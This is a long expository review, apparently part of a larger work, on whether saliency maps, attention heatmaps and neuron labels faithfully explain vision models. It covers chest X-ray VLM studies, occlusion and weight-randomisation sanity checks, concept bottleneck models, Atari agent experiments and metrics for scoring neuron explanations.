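The box around the finding had the lowest share of attention. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 3.1% to 4.4%, so the difference from the shifted box may be chance, but there is no sign of extra attention to the finding. The boxes ranked in the same order in two fine-tuned versions of the model and across groups of layers, so an unlucky choice of layer is unlikely to explain the result.

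The paper then tested several kinds of heatmap on 643 findings with detailed outlines. No heatmap from a VLM had more than 22% of its mass inside the outline. Fine-tuning raised raw attention's score in the pointing game from 7.2% to 42.9%, but the mass inside the outline still did not exceed 21.4%. The pointing game shows this large improvement because it considers only the heatmap's highest point. Attention rollout did no better than a random mask. For the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL, the highest point never fell on a finding. This is worse than guessing and could happen if the peak were always an attention sink near the edge of the image.

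Heatmaps from two classifiers trained on chest X-rays clearly beat a shuffled baseline on every measure in the same tests. So the measures can detect a good map, and X-rays are not too difficult for heatmaps.

*XBench* (2025) found that maps from VLMs matched the regions radiologists marked reasonably well for large findings and much less well for small or diffuse ones. Models trained on chest X-rays did better, and models that recognised findings well also tended to locate them well. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which maps for a nodule spread over most of a lung. In another example, four models all gave the right answer about metal hardware near a shoulder. The maps of the two medical models were concentrated around the hardware, but those of the two general-purpose models were diffuse, so a correct answer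 doesn't imply a well-placed map.

*How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* finds poor grounding in eight medical models and contrasts this with earlier evidence that similar models can ground their answers in photographs of everyday scenes. Results from X-rays may therefore be a poor guide to how well a VLM locates a bicycle wheel. The paper also proposes adjusting a model's attention as it runs, which improved answers on six medical benchmarks.

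Training on human attention is another possible remedy, but it did not work in *CheXthought* (2026). One model was trained on radiologists' written reasoning, and a second was trained on both the reasoning and the coordinates of where the radiologists had attended. On 300 new X-rays, the mean residual correlation between Grad-CAM maps and human attention was 0.083 for the first model and −0.004 for the second. Both values are close to zero, so it is more accurate to say that the coordinates did not help than that they did harm.

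Researchers can also ask a VLM directly where a finding is. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, 2025) laid a grid over CheXlocalize images and prompted models for coordinates. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1% and MedGemma 17.7%, compared with 59.9% for a specialised convolutional network and 80.1% for radiologists. This tests something different from a heatmap, because a model could use the right region without being able to report its coordinates, or report a likely position without having used that region.

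### Typical and atypical cases in the Hyderabad audit

A study led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested whether heatmaps follow the image or the usual position of a disease. MICCAI 2026, a conference on medical image computing, accepted it. The New Indian Express reported that the study compared heatmaps from four VLMs with regions that radiologists had identified on thousands of public chest X-rays. The models were MAIRA-2, which writes radiology reports; MedGemma-4B; the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5; and its medical relative LLaVA-Med-1.5. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian press account, adds that the X-rays came from three public datasets and an extra sample of patients with pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall.

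MAIRA-2 had the best overlap score, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models. The group also compared the maps with simple anatomical templates built from averaged data. The Russian account reports that on typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates. On atypical cases, where the finding differed clearly from the average, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located it from the image.

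The atypical cases matter most. Suppose 70 of 100 patients have a finding in the lower left lung and 30 have it elsewhere. A template that always marks the lower left lung is right for the 70 and wrong for the other 30. A model with the same 70% accuracy may have learned only the usual position. But if it is right for 20 of the 30 unusual patients, it must have used something in the image.

For the same reason, matching a template on typical cases is weak evidence against a model. The template is nearly right on those cases by construction, so even a model that examined every image carefully could hardly beat it. The success of MAIRA-2 and MedGemma on atypical cases, and the lack of a similar result for the LLaVA models, is stronger evidence. MedGemma's result seems inconsistent with its low share of attention in *Attention Without Grounding*, but the two studies used different images and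 baselines, and a heatmap can depend heavily on which layers and heads it combines.

Syed Faizan, the study's principal investigator, suggested to The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. When the group removed diagnostic information, the models located findings less accurately. A model that already has the word "cardiomegaly" can place its map over the heart without detecting anything wrong there. The word then determines where the map falls, though a viewer would assume that the highlighted region led to the word.

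Mirrored images are another way to test whether a model relies on the image or on an organ's usual position. *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) shows its own model's output for X-rays that were flipped left to right and had no side markers. A model that had learned only where the heart usually appears would mark the wrong side of these images.

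The Hyderabad group also asked two radiologists to rate heatmaps for 124 cases. The radiologists preferred MedGemma's maps to MAIRA-2's, the reverse of the overlap ranking. The researchers attribute this to radiologists often needing to examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader map can be more useful than one that fits tightly. With only two raters, the preference could be partly personal. The radiologists were also judging plausibility, and neither their ratings nor the overlap scores measure what drove the models' answers. The group recommends using measures that account for usual anatomy and including radiologists in the evaluation.

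### The same place with different answers

Even a heatmap that follows the image closely may not show what information the model took from the highlighted area. The red square and its colour-swapped version were a simple example of this, and medical scans allow a similar comparison. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) used pairs of scans taken with and without a contrast agent, a substance that makes some tissues stand out. It selected questions that a model answered correctly from the contrast-enhanced scan but incorrectly from the plain one, then compared the attention maps for the two answers.

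The maps' average cosine similarity was about 0.71 on brain scans for both models, and 0.69 and 0.74 on breast scans. These numbers also need a baseline, because attention weights are never negative and so even unrelated maps have a positive similarity. Two large maps filled with random values between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75. Real attention maps tend to have sharper peaks, which would lower the figure for unrelated maps. The results are consistent with the paper's claim that similar attention can accompany right and wrong answers, but they don't establish how similar the maps really were.

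A method can also improve overlap by using information that the model never had. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* presents PACE, which multiplies a classifier's heatmap by a second signal the classifier never received. The paper acknowledges that this shifts the map towards whatever is abnormal in the image and away from the classifier's own evidence. The resulting map may help find disease, but it explains the classifier less well.

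Testing whether a model needs the highlighted region requires changing the image. *Attention Without Grounding* and *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) do this by covering or swapping X-rays.

### Concept scores and distant pixels

Each unit in the bottleneck of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is meant to respond to a named concept, such as "wing". In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) computed saliency maps for such units in models trained on photographs of birds. The map for a wing concept covered the whole bird, not just the wing.

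A likely explanation is that all pictures of a species have the same concept labels in the usual version of this dataset. A network can therefore recognise the species from the whole bird and produce the right score for its wings, even in a picture where the wings are out of sight, and training does not penalise this shortcut.

The saliency methods could also cause the broad maps. Input gradients measure sensitivity rather than contribution, and later layers have mixed information from different positions, so a map may look broad even if the concept depends mostly on the wing. If so, saliency methods may be unsuited to concept layers, and a poor map does not prove that the unit has the wrong name.

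In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this problem by changing parts of the input that should be irrelevant to a concept and recording whether the concept's score changed. If hiding a bird's tail lowers the score for "yellow beak" from 0.9 to 0.4, that score depended on the tail, whatever a heatmap shows. They found that many concept-based models fail such tests. However, hiding part of a picture creates an unusual image, which may cause some of the change in the score.

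Using context is sometimes reasonable. If a leaf covers half of a beak, the rest of the bird is good evidence of the beak's colour, and a person would use it too. But a score of 0.9 for "yellow beak" suggests that the model detected a yellow beak, when it may have detected only a bird of a kind that usually has one. The difference matters when a bird of that species has a beak of another colour. More recent work on CBMs reports concepts that models score as present from context alone, which violates the condition that a pattern should not appear when its concept is absent.

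Two proposed fixes tie each concept more closely to a region of the image. The Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model (LCBM, 2025) learns a prototype for each concept, which is a vector representing the concept's typical appearance in a small region. It uses the prototype to find the region from which to predict the concept. SL-CBM (2026) produces a map for each concept as part of the model and adds terms to the training objective to make the maps more coherent.

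Better overlap from these models is encouraging but needs a further check, because a model trained to produce well-placed maps may still base its scores partly on other areas of the image. If the model scores "yellow beak" from the patch on the beak, the vector for that patch may still contain information from the tail. Raman and colleagues' test would detect this, because changing the tail would change the score while the map stayed on the beak.

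## What happens when the image or the model is changed

Interventions can test both concept scores and heatmaps. For example, researchers can hide a bird's tail and see whether the score for "yellow beak" changes. To test heatmaps, they can scramble the model's weights and check that the heatmaps change, or alter different parts of the image and check that the output changes most when the altered part was bright in the heatmap.

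### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned, which is stored in numbers called weights. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a heatmap that explains what the network learned should change greatly when the weights are randomised. They randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

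Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, since their maps changed when layers of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of input gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Edges often lie on the object that a classifier names, so a viewer could easily accept such a map as an explanation.

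A viewer could still make out the bird in the Integrated Gradients map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradients are. For a white digit on a black background, where the background pixels are zero, even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit.

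Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed some of these failures to the tasks. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so similar maps would be correct for both. They combined two photographs in each picture, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation now highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. The evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, a method Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but it is safer here because the task determines which photograph the network needs.

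Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in how the test compares maps. A common similarity score, SSIM, includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is 1 for identical maps and 0.01 / 2.01 = 0.005 for unrelated ones. A method that produced pure noise would therefore pass with an excellent score. Input gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well.

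Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In their occlusion tests, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat input gradients and Integrated Gradients. Randomisation tests had given the opposite ranking.

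The choice of similarity measure affects how much a map seems to change when the model is randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a classifier and compared maps from one of its own methods before and after. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, suggesting no change, but their structural similarity (SSIM) was only about 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, yet the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped hardly more than expected by chance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right if the task allows the correct map to differ between the original and randomised networks. A map that stays the same in such a case can't be explaining what the network learned, but a larger change does not make a map better.

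### Moving named objects in Atari games

Randomizing a model's weights doesn't test statements that name a concept or object. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested such statements about agents, which are networks trained to play video games. They first collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers. In all 46, bright regions were taken to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour, but only three had further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver and mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that could disprove this.

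Their own method turns a claim into an experiment:

1. Write the claim in a fixed form: certain named objects are bright, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.
2. Choose a change to the game that should leave the concept intact. For example, moving a wall of bricks sideways leaves any tunnel through it a tunnel.
3. Make the change in the game's internal state and let the game draw the new screen. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object.
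4. Compute a heatmap for the new screen and average it over a box around each named object.
5. Compare the result with the original. If the agent has learned the concept and the heatmap reflects it, the brightness should follow the object.

They did this with three kinds of heatmap, based on gradients, on blurring small regions and on masking whole objects.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel was bright in the heatmap of the original screen. It became dimmer when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks to the left and brighter when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. The experiment did not measure where the agent sent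 the ball. The agent may have learned to use tunnels only in some places, or the heatmap may fail to show that it uses them elsewhere. Either way, the original heatmap was poor evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels.

In Amidar, the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. In the heatmaps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed or made it count down from 3,000. The total reward changed in all four cases, usually because the agent died early, while the brightness of the score stayed close to the original. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.041 and 0.274. The heatmap correctly showed that the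 score mattered to the agent, but gave little indication of how much harm a particular change would do.

Enemies in Amidar also seemed to become brighter in the heatmaps as they approached the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. If they did, distance and brightness should have a clear negative correlation for each of the five enemies, but across 1,000 frames the correlations in the object-based maps ranged from −0.298 to 0.119. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039. In the blur-based maps, all five enemies were slightly brighter when closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but moving the enemies had no consistent effect on those maps either. Something else that varied during play, such as the player's position on the board, could have produced the pattern.

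Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can help form hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. They studied only two games and an arbitrarily chosen agent, so their results don't establish how often claims based on these maps are wrong. The survey's finding that such claims had rarely been checked is more general.

### Covering an X-ray patch by patch

No one can move a heart within an X-ray as easily as Toybox moves a tunnel, so tests on medical images usually cover part of the picture. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan used patch occlusion with a grey fill on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, matching the 256 image tokens of MedGemma. For each patch they recorded the change:

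δ = m(original) − m(patch covered)

Here m is the margin by which the model favours its answer. Suppose m is 2.0 for the answer "yes, the heart is enlarged". Covering a patch on the edge of the heart lowers m to 1.4, so δ for that patch is 0.6. Covering a patch on the shoulder raises m to 2.1, so δ for that patch is −0.1. The 256 values of δ form a causal map of where the image affected the answer.

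Sadanandan and Behzadan then compared the causal map with the attention map by rank correlation. The result is 1 if both maps put the patches in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around findings:

| Model | Correlation of attention with causal map | 95% confidence interval | Share of causal map inside the box |
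|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in five layers | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 | 0.5% |

(Qwen3-VL used a coarser grid of 8 by 8 to save memory.)

The negative values are statistically reliable but small. At a correlation of −0.1, the amount of attention a patch received predicts almost nothing about how much it mattered. Reading the heatmap as an explanation assumes a clearly positive correlation. In MedGemma, the radiologists' boxes also contained more of the causal map than of the attention map, so the base model's answers depended on the marked findings somewhat more than its attention suggested.

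LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is misleading. The model gave the same answer with the text alone on 99.1% of questions, so covering any one patch could have had little effect. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches, so it can be positive even when all the effects are tiny.

Changing the type of heatmap did not help. Sadanandan and Behzadan ranked patches by how much covering each one changed the margin, whether that weakened or strengthened the answer. For base MedGemma, the correlation with this ranking was −0.263 for raw attention, −0.257 for attention rollout and −0.276 for Integrated Gradients. For RISE, which covers many random parts of an image at once and averages the results, it was 0.010, because the model barely reacted to the masks.

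On VinDr-CXR, another annotated set of X-rays, the correlations with raw attention were weak but positive, at 0.061 for the base model and 0.061 and 0.053 for the fine-tuned ones. These results suggest that attention has little to do with which single patches matter, and that small differences between datasets determine whether the correlation is positive or negative. They are also evidence against the idea that attention systematically avoids the important patches.

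The difference between the classifiers and the VLMs is not clear-cut. The two X-ray classifiers that Sadanandan and Behzadan used as positive controls beat a shuffled baseline, but one had only 20.9% of its mass inside the radiologists' outlines, close to the 22% ceiling for VLMs. The fine-tuned MedGemma also beat the shuffled baseline on at least one measure for eight of the ten conditions.

There is no published correlation between the classifiers' heatmaps and a causal map either, so it is unclear what a good heatmap would score on the patch test. The nearest substitute is an insertion test, which restores an image piece by piece, starting where the heatmap is brightest, and measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers. One classifier scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 when the order was random. That gain of 0.024 is real but small, and the differences for the VLMs were at most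 0.024 in either direction.

Sadanandan and Behzadan had no access to attention in CheXagent, a VLM specialised in chest X-rays, so they covered the whole box a radiologist had drawn around a finding and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the finding lowered the margin by 0.568 more than covering the random area. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, which could be due to chance. So a medical VLM can base its answer on the marked finding, at least on some datasets.

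### When attention does predict the effect

Attention maps from other models have done much better. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a VLM with a component trained to select image regions for each step of its reasoning. On V\*, a visual search benchmark, the model answered 83.8% of questions correctly. Covering the regions with the most attention reduced accuracy to 36.5%, while covering the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. Training a component to select regions probably explains much of the difference from MedGemma, whose attention was not trained for this.

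Ordinary VLMs can also attend to the right place without using it well. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that attention in deep layers often fell on the relevant evidence even when the answer was wrong, and that highlighting this evidence in the input improved the answers. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), a classifier given 11 features of a VLM's attention had an accuracy of only 52% to 55%, close to chance, in predicting whether the VLM's answer was correct. However, the paper's interventions showed that the models depended on their attention to answer. A heatmap averaged over heads may also hide the few heads that influence the output.

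### Building the map from answers

*AnswerMap* asks a VLM whether each horizontal or vertical strip of the image contains the thing in the query, instead of using attention. It needs only the probability of "yes" for each strip, so it also works with closed models that report the probabilities of their first word.

A finer grid makes the strips too thin to recognise anything in, and agreement with the model's own pointing got worse when the number of strips in each direction rose from 6 to 40. Multiplying a map made with three strips in each direction by one made with five worked better. This takes 16 questions (6 + 10), the same as an 8 by 8 grid. Because 3 and 5 have no common divisor above 1, the inner boundaries of the strips never coincide, and together they divide each side of the image into seven parts.

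The paper checks the maps in two ways. The agreement test asks the model to point at the object and calculates the probability that the map scores the chosen cell above a random one, so 0.5 is chance. The deletion test covers the eight highest of 64 cells in grey and counts how many correct answers change. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B with the 8 by 8 grid:

| Map | Agreement with pointing | Correct answers changed by deletion | Seconds per map |
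|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 0.41 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 1.80 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8% | 0.18 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 0.07 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | |

The deletion test is more important than agreement with pointing because it changes the image and measures the effect on the original answer. Agreement with pointing shows that the model locates a named thing consistently when asked in two ways, but the model could do that without using the location in its answer. AnswerMap does only slightly better than occlusion on the deletion test. With the three other models tested, the difference was less than one percentage point, so AnswerMap's main benefit for those models is speed. Both methods do far better than raw attention. Deleting the regions raw attention highlighted changed more answers than deleting random regions,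 but fewer than half as many as deleting the regions AnswerMap highlighted.

AnswerMap can also help detect when a model reports an object that isn't in the image. Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times when asked whether a particular object was in an image, and 223 of those answers were wrong. When a correct "yes" was paired at random with a wrong one, the map's highest value was larger for the correct answer 83.3% of the time. Yet covering the part of the image where the map was brightest reversed 69.5% of the wrong answers and only 41.0% of the correct ones. A region can therefore cause a model to answer that a dog is present even though the region contains no dog.

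### What covering a region can miss

Every occlusion test replaces the region it covers with something else, and the replacement may itself affect the model. On a chest X-ray, a grey patch could look like an opacity, an area of lung that appears abnormally dense. When Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the CheXagent test with a blurred patch, the effect on VinDr-CXR rose from 0.568 to 0.692, so the grey fill had not created it. None of the fills they tried made the correlation between attention and the causal map positive. In *AnswerMap*, blurring the chosen cells changed 54.0% of the answers, almost the same share as covering them in grey.

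Covered images are also unlike anything in the training data. Atrey and colleagues note that a network's response to such images may not be well defined, and Binder and colleagues make a similar point about occlusion tests. One remedy, called remove-and-retrain, is to remove the highlighted pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on what is left. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applied this test and found that accuracy fell steeply as more of the highlighted pixels were removed. The new classifier was trained on incomplete images, so their unfamiliarity can't explain the drop. But because it is a different network, the result shows only that the pixels carried useful information, and doesn't establish that the original network used them.

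Occlusion can also miss evidence that is duplicated, as with the two red squares, or spread across one large object. An enlarged heart that fills a quarter of an X-ray covers 64 of the 256 patches. Covering any one of them leaves 63 in view, so the margin may barely move even if the model relies entirely on the heart. The causal map would then be nearly flat over the heart, and an attention map that correctly highlighted the heart would score poorly against it. This could explain some of the low correlations in the X-ray study, and covering the whole heart at once, as in the CheXagent test, would show whether it does. Testing every pair of patches would take 32,640 runs per image and still leave most of the heart visible in each run.

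Showing the model each part of the image on its own, as AnswerMap does, avoids this problem but can credit a part that the model didn't need. A model asked whether a photograph contains a wheel may answer "yes" when shown only a strip with a bicycle's wheel, even if it recognised the whole bicycle in the full photograph and would have given the same answer with both wheels hidden.

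## Are the names correct?

A well-placed heatmap does not guarantee a correct label. If a unit called "wheel" responds to anything round, its heatmap will still fall on the wheel in a picture of a bicycle. To check the name, researchers have to test what else activates the unit and whether any wheels don't activate it. A dispute in the autumn of 2026 over one much-studied unit shows how hard this can be.

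### A neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google developed in 2014, is active on cat faces and car fronts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it in *Zoom In* (2020) as a clear example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* also describes as polysemantic a neuron that is active on cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. The standard explanation was superposition, in which several concepts share the same units.

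Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that reading in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. In extracts quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata recalls returning to a grid of pictures he had seen hundreds of times and asking what one thing they might all show. He decided that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

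Other pictures fit this label. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

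The pool table and the bullet train are the best evidence here, because someone who believed in a cat-and-car neuron would have no reason to expect a response to either. The dobermann and the snail are much weaker evidence, because the old cat-and-car label also implies that the neuron should stay inactive for both.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects V shapes instead of cats and cars. It leaves open whether a V shape alone is enough to activate the neuron strongly, or whether the neuron responds best to a V that is part of a cat or a car.

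### Several labels for the same activations

A list of pictures that activate a neuron can't settle that question, because it leaves out how strongly each one does so. Suppose the activations were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | Activation | Cat or car? | V shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 10 | yes | yes |
| Front of a car, at an angle | 9 | yes | yes |
| Corner of a pool table | 4 | no | yes |
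| V-shaped flame | 3 | no | yes |
| Dobermann's face | 0 | no | no |
| Snail's shell | 0 | no | no |

"Cat or car" fits perfectly if an analyst counts the neuron as active above 5, and "V shape" fits perfectly if the threshold is 2. An analyst can also skip the threshold and correlate the activations for the six pictures with each label, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation is 0.93 for "cat or car" and 0.78 for "V shape". If the pool table's activation were 9 and the flame's were 8, the correlations would be 0.58 and 0.99. The better label changes even though the same pictures activate the neuron in both cases.

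The neuron might also be detecting a pose. Cammarata, quoted in thezvi's article, says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A V printed on a sheet of paper has the contour but no pose, so the neuron's response to it would help decide between the contour and pose labels.

It's also easier to find a common property after seeing the pictures than before. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* invents a neuron active on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, and suggests that they are all made in Italy. Cammarata's supporters can take this as a reason to look harder for what unites a neuron's pictures, but it is equally a reason for caution, since a determined person can find something in common among many unrelated things.

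The usual safeguard is to use the label to predict how the neuron will respond to new pictures before running them through the network. This takes some care with labels like "pointed" or "V-shaped". A dobermann has a long, narrow muzzle, so someone who did not know the result might well have expected the neuron to respond to it. Atrey and colleagues dealt with a similar difficulty in Atari games by writing each claim in a fixed form and then moving the objects it named.

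Cammarata makes a larger claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity) have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, but could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons in 2023. The sampling error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points, so the 70% figure depends mostly on what counts as one meaning.

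Some of Cammarata's names are easier to check than others. One neuron responded mainly to "pr", but also to strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they also contained "pr" words, a check anyone can repeat. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalisation and would count the result as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, though a critic could reasonably count the meanings separately.

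Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes roughly this objection. IBTimes UK reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. thezvi warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures are not directly comparable. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. The V shape seems to describe well what 4e:55's known pictures have in common, but it has not yet been shown to be the best single label.

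### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

In the argument over 4e:55, the label "cat or car" is too narrow if the neuron responds to V shapes in general, while "V shape" is too broad if it responds only to cats and cars. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that most wrong labels are closely related to one of these two mistakes, and they tested whether the usual scores for labels can detect them.

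They treat a label as a prediction of when a unit is active, which gives "precision" and "recall" particular meanings:

precision = pictures with the concept and an active unit / pictures with the concept

recall = pictures with the concept and an active unit / pictures with an active unit

Some other work swaps these two names because it treats the unit as a prediction of the concept. In the earlier example, a "wheel" pattern appeared in 95 of 100 pictures with a wheel and 495 of 9,900 without one. Under the definitions used here, its precision is 95 / 100 = 0.95, but its recall is only 95 / 590 = 0.16. Intersection over union (IoU), computed over pictures instead of pixels, is 95 / (590 + 100 − 95) = 0.16. Reporting only the precision would give a very misleading picture of the label.

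High recall can mislead in the opposite way. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct label is "pet", recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat". Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than all the other labels.

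Recall matters particularly because many researchers measure only that. They show people the pictures that activate a unit most and ask whether the label describes them. This measures recall, the share of highly active pictures that contain the concept. People who see only top pictures of dogs and cats will agree that "animal" fits, because they never see the bear. Achtibat and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because they read names such as "black eyes" from the pictures in which a channel was most relevant.

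### Two checks on the scores

To find out which scores are reliable, Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately damaged correct labels. They began with a list that records, for every picture, whether the concept is present, and changed it in two ways:

1. In the missing labels test, each 1 in the list becomes 0 with probability one half. The concept is then too narrow.
2. In the extra labels test, randomly chosen 0s become 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled. The concept is then too broad.

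A useful score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, and recorded the share of units for which it happened. They tested 18 measures on vision and language models. The units included neurons in hidden and final layers, the concept units of concept bottleneck models (CBMs) and the outputs of linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's activations. The table gives the average results for some of the measures:

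| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The mean activation difference is a unit's average activation on pictures with the concept minus its average on the rest. Inverse AUC is the probability that a picture with the concept activates the unit more than a picture without it. The F1-score combines precision and recall. Only IoU, the F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC passed both tests, including a version for idealised units. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds.

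Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on ten of 100,000 pictures and the label is correct for every picture. Adding ten false labels leaves 99,990 pictures on which label and unit agree, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9999, too little to count. IoU falls from 1 to 10 / 20 = 0.5. Every measure except recall passed the extra labels test for idealised units active on more than a tenth of the inputs.

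Accuracy can be misleading when a concept is rare. If 1% of pictures show a yellow beak, a unit that never detects one is still 99% accurate. This matters for concept bottleneck models (CBMs) because Oikarinen and colleagues list accuracy as the measure used to evaluate the original model's concept units. It matters even more for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose training encourages each feature to be active only rarely.

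The way inputs are sampled can make a good measure unreliable. To save labelling costs, some researchers take half of their sample from the inputs that activate a unit most and the other half at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation from 25 inputs of each kind, it fell in only 60.3% of cases when they added extra labels, compared with 99.9% with uniform sampling. For example, a unit that responds only to dogs might be labelled "animal". All 25 top pictures show dogs, which are animals. If 2% of the other pictures show some other animal, there is a 60% chance that the 25 random pictures contain none, and the label will then look perfect.

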